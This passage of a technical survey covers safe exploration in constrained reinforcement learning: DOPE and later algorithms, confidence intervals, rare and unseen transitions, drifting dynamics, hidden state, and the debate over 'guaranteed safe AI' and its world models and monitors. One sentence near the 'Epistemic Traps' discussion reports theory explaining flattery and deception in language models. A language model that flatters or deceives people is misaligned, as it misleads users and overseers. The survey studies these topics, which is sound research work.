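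OptCMDP, which Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta published in 2020, searches for a policy and a plausible model together and requires only that the policy meet the limit in that model. This never excludes the best safe policy, but it admits policies that may break the limit under the true transition probabilities. The bound on the total excess cost, counting only the episodes above the limit, grows like S√(AH⁴K) over K episodes, the same rate as the bound on regret. The average excess per episode shrinks, but the agent may have to break the limit to get the data it needs.

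A purely pessimistic agent has the opposite problem, because it avoids every untried action and so never collects the data that could show the action to be safe. Algorithms that must be safe throughout therefore start from a safe baseline policy, whose expected cost C_b the designer knows beforehand to be below C. The difference d = C − C_b is the safety margin. The baseline policy alone isn't enough to learn from, since it may never visit some states that a better policy would use.

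### How DOPE chooses a policy

Bura and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE (Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration), combines an optimistic choice of model with a pessimistic cost. Before each episode, it puts an empirical Bernstein interval around every transition probability, using the radius with doubled coefficients discussed earlier. The last term of this radius is 14L/(3n), where L = ln(2SAHK/δ).

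Let B(s, a) be the sum of these radii over all next states, for one pair at one step of the episode. The agent doesn't know the costs either, so it estimates them by averages ĉ(s, a) with a Hoeffding radius b(s, a). It then plans with a raised cost,

c̃(s, a) = ĉ(s, a) + b(s, a) + H·B(s, a).

Actions with little data therefore look expensive. To keep the agent from avoiding them altogether, DOPE also raises their estimated rewards, by

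(3H/d)·b(s, a) + (H²/d)·B(s, a).

Bura and colleagues minimize a second kind of cost instead of maximizing reward, so they subtract this bonus, which has the same effect.

DOPE now looks for the policy and plausible model that give the highest raised reward while keeping the raised cost in that model within C. This is again a linear program. Each variable is the probability of being in state s at step h, taking action a and landing in s', and the confidence intervals become linear inequalities between these variables. With 21 states, two actions and ten steps, the program has 8,820 variables, which is small for current solvers.

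Early on, the raised costs are so high that no policy satisfies the program's constraints, so DOPE follows the baseline policy for the first K₀ episodes.

### Why the added cost is enough

The proof compares two models for the policy π that DOPE has chosen: the true model p and the plausible model q that came out of the linear program. Let J_p and J_q be the policy's expected total costs in the two models, and let W_{h+1}(s') be its true expected cost from state s' onward. The value-difference identity from the previous section gives

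J_p − J_q = E_q[ Σ_h Σ_{s'} (p(s'|s_h, a_h) − q(s'|s_h, a_h))·W_{h+1}(s') ],

where the expectation is over episodes in the model q.

Each W lies between 0 and H, so Bura and colleagues bound the inner sum by H times the L1 distance between p and q. They take this distance to be at most B, but it can be as large as 2B, because p and q both lie within the radii around p̂ and may be on opposite sides of it. Subtracting H/2 from every W, as in the previous section, corrects the error by halving the resulting bound from 2B·H to H·B, as the proof requires.

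It follows that

J_p ≤ J_q + E_q[ Σ_h H·B(s_h, a_h) ].

The true cost of a pair is at most ĉ + b, so J_q is at most the expected sum of ĉ + b in the model q. Adding the two parts gives exactly the expected total of the raised cost c̃ in q, which the linear program keeps below C. So J_p ≤ C, and the policy is safe.

The added cost is highest where the agent knows least, and it is weighted by how often the policy would go there according to q. DOPE can therefore choose a model that is too favorable without breaking the safety limit, because the added cost offsets the largest error this choice could cause. This argument applies to every episode at once, provided that all the confidence intervals are correct.

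The factor H is larger than necessary. At step h, at most H − h costs remain after the transition, so a factor of H − h would be enough. With ten steps and equal radii at each, this would reduce the total penalty for the transitions by 55%.

### Leaving the baseline policy

The linear program has a solution as soon as the baseline policy itself meets the raised limit in the true model. Its cost leaves a margin of d, so this happens once the expected penalty over an episode is at most d. (The cost radius b counts twice here, because ĉ may already be too high by b.) While the agent follows the baseline policy, the penalties over k episodes add up to at most about S√(AH⁴k), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the penalty had exceeded d in every one of them, then

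k·d < S√(AH⁴k), so k < S²AH⁴/d².

This is the order of K₀.

The formula leaves out constants, so a designer can't calculate from it when to stop using the baseline policy. The safety proof also supports a simpler rule. Any solution of the linear program is safe, so the agent can try to solve the program before every episode and use the baseline policy when there is no solution. This also closes a small gap in the argument for K₀, which assumes that the penalty for the baseline policy never rises. With an empirical Bernstein radius, the penalty can rise when a next state appears for the first time, because that state's estimated variance jumps from zero to a positive value.

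The main theorem of Bura and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy DOPE follows is safe and its regret is about

(SH³/d)·√(AK).

The margin d appears in the denominator because meeting the safety limit can reduce reward. The best safe policy may miss the raised limit by some amount x. Mixing it with the baseline policy lets it meet the limit, and the share of the baseline policy needed is about x/d if x is small. Switching entirely to the baseline policy could lose up to H in reward, so the mixture loses up to about Hx/d. DOPE's reward bonus is just large enough to offset this loss, which keeps the planning optimistic. The regret then comes from adding up the bonuses.

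As with UCBVI, the proof contains another term besides the leading one, here of order S⁴H⁹A/d². For 21 states, two actions, ten steps and a margin of 4, that term alone exceeds the largest possible regret until the agent has completed about 2.4 trillion episodes. The safety guarantee, however, holds from the first episode.

### The experiments

Bura and colleagues tested DOPE in three small simulated environments and averaged 20 runs in each.

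- In the first, three states form a circle, and the agent either moves on or stays put. Every transition is deterministic. Staying costs 1, and an episode of six steps has a limit of 3.
- In the second, a base station streams video to a device whose buffer holds up to 20 packets. In each of ten steps, the agent chooses a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or a slow one, which does so with probability 0.1. It tries to keep the buffer from running empty, but may use the fast service only five times per episode on average.
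- In the third, a shop with room for six items decides each day of the week how many to buy. It maximizes revenue while keeping purchase and storage costs below a limit.

They compared DOPE with OptCMDP and two algorithms that aim for no violations. AlwaysSafe, by Simão, Jansen and Spaan, works when the designer can separate safety-relevant features from the rest, which makes it possible to derive a safe baseline policy. It uses a rule of thumb to tighten the limit and has no regret guarantee. OptPess-LP, by Tao Liu and colleagues, raises costs and rewards as DOPE does, but plans in the estimated model instead of choosing an optimistic model from the set. Its regret bound is larger than DOPE's by a factor of √S.

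OptCMDP had low regret but was the only algorithm to break the safety limit, which it did in all three environments. AlwaysSafe applied only to the circle environment, where the regret of both its variants kept growing in proportion to the number of episodes, K. OptPess-LP followed the baseline policy for so long that its regret also grew almost linearly. DOPE's regret grew linearly while it used the baseline policy and then like √K. A less cautious baseline policy reduced DOPE's regret slightly.

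These results support the claim that choosing an optimistic model speeds up safe learning, but the comparison has weaknesses. Bura and colleagues wrote their own code for OptPess-LP and OptCMDP, since none existed, and used the published constants without tuning. The baseline policies were optimal solutions under a much stricter limit, and computing them requires the true model. The main text gives their cost as 20% of the limit, but the appendix gives 10% for the circle and the streaming task. The description of the circle is also inconsistent, because it lists staying put as worse on both counts. The agent would then always move and the limit would never matter, so the numbers probably stand for rewards.

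### What the variance buys and what it costs

The empirical Bernstein radius helps most when an action always has the same result. The estimated probability is then 1 for one next state and 0 for all others, so every variance is zero and the penalty is

H·S·14L/(3n).

When a transition is nearly deterministic, the width of its empirical Bernstein interval shrinks like 1/n in the number of observations n, whereas the width of a Hoeffding interval shrinks like 1/√n. In an environment with mostly predictable transitions, the agent can therefore clear most actions as safe much sooner than it could with a method that ignores the variance.

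The drawback is the last term, which the formula adds for each of the S next states, including those that never occur. The streaming task has 21 states, H = 10 and two actions. With K = 100,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, L is 21.2, and the resulting penalty is about 20,800/n. The agent must therefore try an action about 21,000 times, in the same state and at the same step of the episode, before the penalty drops below one cost unit. But the buffer can change by at most one packet per step, so only three next states are possible. With this knowledge built in, the agent would need only 3,000 visits.

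The table compares several radii for a deterministic transition. Every row uses the same total failure probability for the transitions, and the penalty is H times either the L1 radius or the sum of the radii.

| Radius | Visits needed, 21 possible next states | Visits needed, three known next states |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding for each next state | 520,000 | 9,700 |
| Empirical Bernstein, as in DOPE | 21,000 | 3,000 |
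| Empirical Bernstein without the doubled coefficients | 12,000 | 1,600 |
| L1 ball | 6,900 | 4,300 |

With 21 next states, the empirical Bernstein radius needs 1/25 as many visits as Hoeffding's. The L1 ball needs even fewer, although it ignores the variance. DOPE's penalty falls below the L1 ball's only after about 63,000 visits. Knowing which next states are possible matters more here than the choice of inequality.

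Real streaming is random, and DOPE does worse in that case. If the device plays a packet with probability 1/2 at each step, the fast service has three fairly likely results in most states. DOPE's full penalty then falls below one cost unit only after about 44,000 visits, and it stays above the L1 ball's penalty however much data the agent collects.

These numbers limit how soon DOPE can leave the baseline policy. After k episodes, no pair has more than k visits at any given step, so the penalty is at least 20,800/k at each of the ten steps. The total penalty must fit under the limit of 5, so the linear program can't have a solution before episode 41,600, whatever the data. The formula for K₀ gives about 550,000 episodes at a margin of 4, ignoring constants and logarithms. With three known next states, the earliest episode at which the program could have a solution would be about 6,000.

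DOPE's penalty is larger than necessary partly because it multiplies every transition error by H, regardless of the costs that follow. For example, a policy that ignores the buffer level uses the fast service equally often from every state, so errors in the transition probabilities can't change its expected cost, but DOPE still applies the full penalty. DOPE+, which Kihyun Yu and colleagues published in 2025, has a tighter penalty and uses the law of total variance in its analysis. According to *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026), this reduces the factor H³ in the leading term to H^2.5.

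### Mixing in the baseline policy

Zuo and Stradi study a harder problem, in which rewards may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next while transition probabilities and average costs stay fixed. There can be several limits, and all of them must hold in every episode. Their starting point is S-OPS, an algorithm from 2025 that doesn't wait for a safe candidate policy. It computes an upper limit w on the candidate's expected cost, using the worst plausible model. If w exceeds C, the agent tosses a biased coin before the episode and follows the baseline policy with probability

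λ = (w − C)/(w − C_b),

and the candidate otherwise. The expected cost is then at most λC_b + (1 − λ)w = C.

This works even if the agent knows nothing about the candidate, because no policy can have a cost above H. In the streaming task, with a baseline policy whose expected cost is 1, λ is (10 − 5)/(10 − 1) = 5/9. The agent can explore freely in an average of four episodes out of nine from the start, whereas DOPE would follow the baseline policy for tens of thousands of episodes. DOPE could use the same mixture during its first K₀ episodes. The mixture meets the limit only in expectation over the coin toss. Once the coin has selected the candidate, that episode's expected cost may be as high as 10.

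Zuo and Stradi prove that the regret of S-OPS grows in proportion to √T/d over T episodes. The earlier analysis had a factor of 1/d² instead of 1/d for margins d below 1. The bound improves because a risky candidate rarely runs, and the new analysis counts its errors only in proportion to how often it does. When states are counted the same way, the leading term matches DOPE's, even though S-OPS allows the rewards to change arbitrarily. The set of plausible models has a separate interval for each next state, as in DOPE, and the costs have their own radii.

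A small margin may mean that the designer chose a poor baseline policy. Suppose the baseline policy for the streaming task costs 4.9, which leaves a margin of 0.1. A policy that never uses the fast service costs nothing and leaves a margin of 5. A second algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a larger margin, mixing in the original baseline policy to stay safe during the search. It computes an optimistic estimate of the largest achievable margin and a pessimistic estimate of the margin of the policy it has found. When the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, it stops searching and runs S-OPS with the new baseline policy. In the example, the new policy's margin is at least 2.5, so the leading term of the regret bound falls by a factor of 25.

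If ρ is the largest achievable margin, the regret of MA-OPS grows like √T/ρ + 1/(dρ), ignoring other quantities. Zuo and Stradi also prove a lower bound of the same form for every algorithm that keeps to the limits with high probability. These algorithms therefore can't avoid the 1/(dρ) regret from starting with a poor baseline policy, but it doesn't grow with the length of the run.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same mixing rule for an agent with several objectives, such as speed and energy use. The agent looks for a safe policy that no other safe policy beats on one objective without losing on another. Removing the unsafe policies from the usual list of such compromises can miss some of these safe policies, because an unsafe policy may have kept them off the list. With high probability, the paper's algorithm, CSTRL, never breaks a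 limit if the designer knows a baseline policy and its costs. If the costs are unknown, the agent first runs the baseline policy to estimate them. If the policy is unknown too, the total violation is bounded by a constant that doesn't depend on the length of the run.

CSTRL uses Hoeffding-type radii for both transitions and costs. Its transition radius is the same for every next state, so the radii for all S next states add up to a multiple of S/√n. DOPE's square-root terms add up to at most a multiple of √(S/n). This is consistent with the guarantees, since the bound of Li and colleagues contains S^(3/2) where DOPE's contains S. In large models, this smaller power of S is the main theoretical gain from using the variance of each transition.

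### Limits at every step

A limit on the total cost lets the agent offset a dangerous step with several harmless ones. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, rule this out by requiring the average cost of each action to stay below a threshold. An action is also unsafe if it can lead to a state from which the agent cannot continue safely. CSTRL also has a version that limits single steps, but it averages the cost over all the states the agent might be in at that step, which is a weaker requirement.

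The SVAE algorithm doesn't need a baseline policy. It treats an action as potentially safe until the data show otherwise, so it exceeds the threshold while it learns. The total excess grows at most like H√(SAK), plus a term that is logarithmic in K. If every action above the threshold exceeds it by at least some fixed gap, the whole bound grows only logarithmically with K.

SVAE's exploration bonus is an empirical Bernstein radius that contains the estimated variances of the reward and of the next state's value. To decide whether an action is too costly, SVAE uses a Hoeffding-type radius, √(2ι/n), where ι is the log factor. Zuo and colleagues leave the variance out of this second radius because an unsafe action may show no variation in cost until a rare, very costly outcome occurs.

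That is a good reason not to rely on the sample variance alone, but the 1/n term of the empirical Bernstein bound already allows for such outcomes. Ignoring the variance can also make SVAE slower to exclude an unsafe action. Suppose an action's cost is always 0.1 above the threshold. At the streaming task's sizes, ι is about 27, and SVAE tries the action about 5,400 times at a given step before excluding it. An empirical Bernstein bound with the same log factor would exclude it after about 630 tries.

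Rare transitions make unsafe actions harder to identify. If an otherwise harmless action leads to a dead end once in a hundred tries, the agent must take it about a hundred times as often to collect the same evidence about the dead end as it would if the action always led there. The regret bound has a separate term for this difficulty. The bound also implies that a safety threshold can make learning easier, because it may rule out the actions with the most random results. If the total reward doesn't vary under any safe policy, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes.

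A method can guarantee safety at every step when the agent knows more. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) considers a Mars rover that knows where each move will take it but not how safe the terrain is, so it needs no transition bound. The rover starts in an area known to be safe, assumes that safety changes gradually from place to place, and enters a new location only if it can also get back. Its confidence radius uses a known limit on the measurement noise instead of an estimated variance. In tests on artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, the rover never entered an unsafe location and found nearly three times as many safe ones as an older method.

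### Learning from a simulator

If the agent can learn in a simulator, violations during training harm nobody, and only the final policy has to respect the limit. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this case. Its algorithm samples every state–action pair equally often, builds a set of plausible models and then plans once. It needs neither a baseline policy nor a penalty. It still plans optimistically, but to ensure that a feasible policy exists rather than to explore. There may be no policy that meets the limit under the estimated model, but if the plausible set contains the true model, some policy meets the limit under at least one model in the set.

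With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's expected reward is within ε of the best safe policy's, and its expected cost exceeds each of the N limits by at most ε. The total number of samples is

(256/ε²)·S²AH³·ln(12(N + 2)SAH/δ).

The number of limits appears only inside the logarithm, so going from one limit to 100 requires only 28% more samples for the sizes of the streaming task and δ = 0.05. However, the theorem applies only if ε is below 0.153, and at ε = 0.15 it requires about 127 billion samples. A designer who can't accept any excess can lower the limits by ε before planning, as long as some policy meets the lower limits.

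For each transition probability, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues use the smaller of a Hoeffding radius and an empirical Bernstein radius. The last term of their Bernstein radius is too small, because it has 2/(3n) where Maurer and Pontil's theorem has 7/(3(n − 1)). If δ′ is the failure probability allowed for one transition and the true probability of a next state is just above 2 ln(4/δ′)/(3n), that state is missing from all n samples with probability about (δ′/4)^(2/3). When that happens, the interval excludes the true probability. In the streaming task, the chance of this error is more than 70 times the allowed δ′. Using Maurer and Pontil's term corrects the interval and changes only the part of the radius that shrinks fastest as n grows.

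An agent that has to reach states by acting cannot sample every pair equally often, and HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues note that some states may be too unsafe to sample often. Their second algorithm therefore learns online, updating the same kind of set after each episode. It plans as optimistically as OptCMDP, so it can also break the limits while learning.

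## Transitions never observed and other limits of the guarantee

The guarantees so far assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can always tell which state it is in, and that the transition probabilities never change. If any of these assumptions is false, the set of plausible models may exclude the true model, however small δ is. Even if all three hold, some safety questions remain unanswered because a dangerous transition may be too rare to have occurred yet.

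### Transitions that have never occurred

Suppose an action leads to a hazard with probability 0.0001. An agent that tries the action 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never meeting the hazard. In that case the sample variance is zero, and only the 1/n term of the empirical Bernstein radius keeps the upper limit above zero. An agent that planned with its estimates alone would treat the hazard as impossible.

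For a fixed number of steps, a small upper limit is good enough. If the hazard's chance is at most 0.003 per step, the chance of meeting it within 20 steps is at most 6%. But an agent that repeats the action forever will meet the hazard with probability 1 if the transition is possible, and with probability 0 if it isn't. Kueffner and colleagues compare this to tossing a coin until it lands heads, where no finite number of tails proves that heads is impossible. The interval for the chance of *ever* meeting the hazard therefore stays at [0, 1], no matter how much data the agent collects.

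The designer can resolve this by giving the agent the support, the set of transitions with positive probability. Researchers call this the grey-box setting. It settles the coin example without any tosses. In larger models the agent still needs data, but it can tell from the graph of possible transitions which states can never lead to the hazard. In a weaker version, the designer knows only how many next states each state-action pair has. The agent then knows the support once it has seen that many next states, though the last one may take a long time to appear.

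If the support is unknown, the designer can instead supply a minimum probability p_min, such that every transition has a probability of either zero or at least p_min. Meggendorfer and colleagues trace this assumption to work by Daca and colleagues from 2017. By the exact limit for an outcome that never occurred, ruling out an unseen transition then requires

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p_min)) ≈ ln(1/δ)/p_min.

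For p_min = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, this is about 69,000 visits for one transition. Splitting δ evenly across all 100,000 transitions in the running example gives each a failure probability of one in 100 million and raises the requirement to about 184,000 visits for each state–action pair, or 184 million in total. The agent checks each pair only once, at a count fixed in advance, so by the stack argument it doesn't need a share of δ for every other count.

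The upper limit for an unseen transition falls below p_min after about 446,000 visits per pair with the one-sided empirical Bernstein bound, compared with 921 million with Hoeffding's.

The agent also has to visit every state-action pair that often. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) presents an algorithm for learning tasks with rules such as "keep returning to A and never enter B". The algorithm first finds a policy that can reach a given state, then repeats it until it has tried each action there often enough to declare the unobserved transitions absent. If a hazard with probability 0.0001 exists, an agent that makes all 184,000 visits will land in it about 18 times, so this procedure is suited to a simulator or a setting where hazards do little harm.

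Kueffner and colleagues suggest reserving part of δ, for example half, for learning the support. The agent adds up the lower limits on the probabilities of the next states it has seen from a state-action pair. Once the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, too little probability remains for another next state. If the number of states is also unknown, the agent can use half of the reserved part of δ for the first 1,000 states, a quarter for the next 1,000, and so on. It must still know which actions are available, since one overlooked action could change the result completely.

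Some proofs need more than the correct support. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) requires every estimated probability to be at least three quarters of the true one. The usual Chernoff inequality for relative errors gives a requirement of 32·ln(S²A/δ)/p_min visits per pair, which is 5.9 million in the example.

A guarantee that finitely many samples are enough can also be of little practical use. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) considers a policy that is certain to reach a target eventually. With a known p_min, the paper bounds the number of samples after which the agent will probably have observed a path to the target. The proof uses the smallest possible chance of following a shortest path. In a model with ten states, that path can have nine transitions, so if p_min is 0.0001, this chance is 0.0001⁹,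 or 10⁻³⁶. Learning the support one pair at a time avoids waiting for a whole path of rare transitions to occur in one episode.

Whether p_min or the support is easier to justify depends on the application. Kueffner and colleagues cite chemical reactions as a case for p_min because their rates usually have known bounds. For rare component errors, engineers may know which errors are possible but have no lower bound on their probabilities. Setting p_min too high is dangerous. If the hazard's true probability is one tenth of p_min, the agent has about a 16% chance of declaring it impossible after 184,000 visits.

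### Changing dynamics

Suppose a machine fails in 1% of its first 9,000 tries and then, because a part has worn out, in 5% of the next 1,000. The agent has seen 140 failures in 10,000 tries. At δ = 0.05, its empirical Bernstein interval runs from 0.0095 to 0.0185, so the action passes the 2% rule although it now fails 5% of the time. The interval contains the average failure chance over the 10,000 tries, but the agent needs the failure chance on the next try.

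A sliding window discards old samples. The last 1,000 tries contain 50 failures, which give an interval from 0.019 to 0.081, so the action no longer passes. This works if the chance of failure hardly changes within the window.

Suppose the designer has a drift budget, a known limit b on how much the chance can change from one try to the next. The average over the last w tries then differs from the current chance by at most about bw/2, which the agent adds to its radius. With a failure share of 1% and b equal to one in a million, the widened radius is smallest for a window of about 6,700 tries, where it is 0.0085. A longer window would add more drift error than it removes in sampling error, so the radius stays at that level even if the agent runs for years. If one δ has to cover an unlimited number of windows, the radius grows slowly, because each new window gets a smaller share of δ.

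The agent can't get b from the data, because samples taken before a sudden jump show no sign of it. The budget should also count elapsed time instead of tries, because a pair that the agent hasn't visited for a month may have changed a lot since its last sample.

If nobody can bound the drift, the agent can still monitor its prediction errors. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes this for robots that plan with a learned model. The robot estimates the model's prediction error from live observations and adjusts its safety estimates accordingly. This helps only if the robot survives long enough to observe errors and those errors help predict later ones.

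The betting argument behind the Beta test gives an idea of the delay. Suppose a monitor bets on a failure chance of 5% against the learned model's 1%. If it starts betting when the true chance jumps to 5%, its wealth typically grows a thousandfold within about 170 tries, during which the machine fails eight or nine times. Detection takes somewhat longer when the time of the jump is unknown. That many failures is acceptable if the machine only jams, but not if a failure makes it explode.

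An agent can also cause the change itself. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, mention an autonomous vehicle that has driven a million miles without a test driver stepping in. They say that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but that this may stop being true if people start to drive more aggressively around such vehicles. Even without this change, the evidence is weak, since a million miles without an intervention support a rate below one in a million with only 63% confidence.

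### Hidden state

A road may look the same to a car's sensors whether or not it is icy. Suppose a certain turn causes a skid with probability 0.001 on a dry road and 0.1 on ice. If an agent has made the turn 1,000 times in dry weather and skidded once, the upper end of its interval is 0.014, so the turn passes the 2% rule. The turn still passes on the first icy day, when the chance of a skid is 10%.

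The agent treats two states as one, so its samples don't share a single p. The stack argument also fails, because skids on the same day have a common cause and the next outcome is not independent of the earlier ones. More dry days would make the agent more confident without fixing either problem.

The best remedy is to measure the missing quantity, here the temperature or tire grip, and make it part of the state. Otherwise the agent can treat its recent history as the state. With 100 possible observations and 10 actions, three observations and the two actions between them make 100 million combinations, most of which would get no visits. Both remedies assume that the enlarged state contains everything that matters. Tests can expose a missing variable that varied during data collection, but not one that stayed constant, like the dry weather.

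Kueffner and colleagues point out that their method and the others they discuss require the agent to see its state. If it can't, planning without a time limit is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can solve every such problem, even when the structure of the model is known.

### When no state occurs twice

A robot arm with six joints, each measured to one of 100 angles, has a trillion states. It will hardly ever be in the same state twice, so nearly every interval is [0, 1], which is correct but rules nothing out. The agent has to learn about one state from data on others, which requires an assumption about how the states are related.

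Abstraction groups similar states into cells and counts visits to each cell. The exact position within a cell acts as a hidden state, so the designer needs a limit on how much the transition probabilities vary inside a cell. Kueffner and colleagues note that a planner can allow for this variation by enlarging the set of plausible models. But if the variation can be as large as 0.01, the radius never falls below 0.01. Smaller cells have less variation but also get fewer visits.

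Smoothness is an alternative to fixed cells. The Mars rover of Murali and colleagues estimates how safe a location is by averaging measurements taken within a certain distance. Its designer must know a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how much safety can change per unit of distance. The confidence radius has two parts:

- the Lipschitz constant times the averaging distance, which doesn't shrink with more data;
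- an allowance for measurement noise, which does.

If a location has no measurements within the averaging distance, its radius is infinite. The rover may still enter it if a nearby safe location has a large enough margin, given the Lipschitz constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe location. But a crevasse edge steeper than the assumed limit would break this guarantee, and the error might go undetected until the rover fell in.

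A neural network or another parametric model can generalize much further, but it requires the stronger assumption that some setting of its parameters describes the environment correctly. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents for which no setting does. With enough data, such an agent settles on the parameters that fit best, on average, for the actions it takes. The same actions can then look best under those parameters, so the agent repeats them and collects more of the same data.

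For example, suppose a driving agent's model has one crash probability for all speeds. After enough trips, the agent can estimate this probability with a tiny confidence radius. Since speed has no effect on crashes in its model, it will never see a reason to slow down, no matter what data it collects. The confidence radius measures the error from having too few samples, but here the error comes from the form of the model. Xu and colleagues apply the theory mainly to language models, to explain flattery and deception, but the mathematics covers any agent that learns within a fixed class of models.

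### Average cost and single disasters

Most safety limits in constrained learning apply to the expected cost of an episode. Suppose a breakdown at the start of an episode costs 1 in each of 20 steps and the limit is 0.5. A policy that causes this breakdown in 2.5% of episodes and has no other costs has an expected cost of 0.5, so it meets the limit while causing about 250 breakdowns in 10,000 episodes. Murali and colleagues object to such limits for tasks in which a single violation can do damage.

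Limits at every step, like those of Zuo and colleagues, help only partly because they still apply to an action's average cost. A threshold of 0.01 permits an action that has the maximum cost once in a hundred tries. The rule against actions that can lead to a dead end is stricter, but it depends on the support, the set of transitions with nonzero probability. A one-in-a-million transition can make an action unsafe, and the agent may never have seen it.

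A designer can also limit the probability of disaster directly. If the first entry into a bad state in each episode has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the expected cost of an episode equals the probability of entering a bad state. Existing algorithms can then enforce the limit unchanged, but for a severe disaster the limit must be extremely small. At a probability of one in 1,000 per episode, an agent would still cause about ten disasters in 10,000 episodes.

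Experience alone can hardly establish such small limits. The rule of three also applies to whole episodes under a fixed policy. To show that the chance of any disaster in the next 10,000 episodes is at most 1%, the agent would need a limit of one in a million per episode, which would take about three million disaster-free episodes.

A model can reduce this number if a disaster requires a combination of more common events. Suppose a vehicle crashes only if two sensors fail together. If each sensor passes about 3,700 tests without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence that neither sensor's chance of failure exceeds one in 1,000. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that both fail is then at most one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this kind of calculation as a standard technique of safety engineering. It replaces millions of trials with the assumption of independence.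 If a power cut disabled both sensors once in 10,000 uses, the true chance of a crash would be about 100 times higher than the calculated limit, and the tests would probably not reveal it.

### What "guaranteed safe" requires

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows how reliably the system meets the specification according to the world model.

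The guarantee depends mostly on the world model. The model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of what can happen. It must also represent Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to, and people should be able to audit it.

A set of plausible transition models is similar to the world model that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for human behavior, which contains a set of possible behaviors. Their verifier checks the specification for each behavior, and robust planning does the same for each transition model. On their scale of verifiers, which runs from 0 to 10, a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is at level 9. The upper limits from robust value iteration are bounds of this kind for the models in the set.

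Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this is about 98% for 20 steps and 37% for 1,000. They don't derive ε from data. In a fixed and fully observed environment, a statistical bound on the L1 distance between the true and estimated rows of the transition matrix can provide it, since half that distance limits how often a step in the model has to differ from a real one.

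The final guarantee should also include the failure probability δ. If a policy's chance of disaster is at most one in a million under every plausible model, its overall chance of disaster is at most δ plus one in a million. At δ = 0.05, almost all of that total comes from δ. Lowering δ to one in a million adds only 10.8 to the log factor, which is a tolerable increase. But the total leaves out the chance that an assumption is false. That chance is unlikely to be as small as one in a million, and adjusting the radius doesn't reduce it.

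Critics of the proposal concentrate on this gap. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers used a formal tool to check its software for internal flaws. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, and the tool gave no guarantee about the rest. Dickson accepts rough estimates of failure rates but objects to calling them guarantees. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that a proof relative to a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality.

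Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model has to be sound but needn't be exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature. A monitor can switch to a cautious backup controller when observations contradict the model, and the proof may only need to show that the backup could still recover over the next few steps. Ammann considers the approach suitable for well-understood systems such as electrical grids, but not for chatbots.

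The interval [0, 1] is always sound but uninformative. Statistical bounds help by showing how narrow an interval can be after a given number of samples and still be sound. They can't show that the list of states is complete, that the probabilities are constant or that the specification describes what people care about. The guarantee depends on these conditions, which the word "guaranteed" hides. A conditional guarantee is still worth having, and a monitor can check some of its conditions, so one reader of Ammann's reply went too far in calling monitoring "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee".

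Mistakes in the structure of a world model can matter more than inaccurate probabilities. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested code that language models had written to model games and other situations. Of 135 game models, 134 passed the automatic checks for valid code, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. The game models tended to contain moves or outcomes that the situation didn't support, while models of open-ended situations mostly left out expected parts. Exact matching is a strict test because models that look different can behave identically, and the researchers plan a comparison that allows for this. A planner treats a missing outcome as impossible, just as it does an unseen transition. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone, because errors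 can also enter through observations, memory, planning or execution.

The main public program behind these ideas has since changed course. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, first directed by Dalrymple and now by Ammann. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that specialized ones were no longer worth developing. The program would instead build a broad toolkit for mathematical assurance, possibly starting with a formally verified firewall. This also moves it toward software, where the critics' objection is weakest because code is already a formal object. The program's revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), still includes monitoring whether observations fit the world model. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust comes to depend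 on the specifications and assumptions, which people must understand and check.
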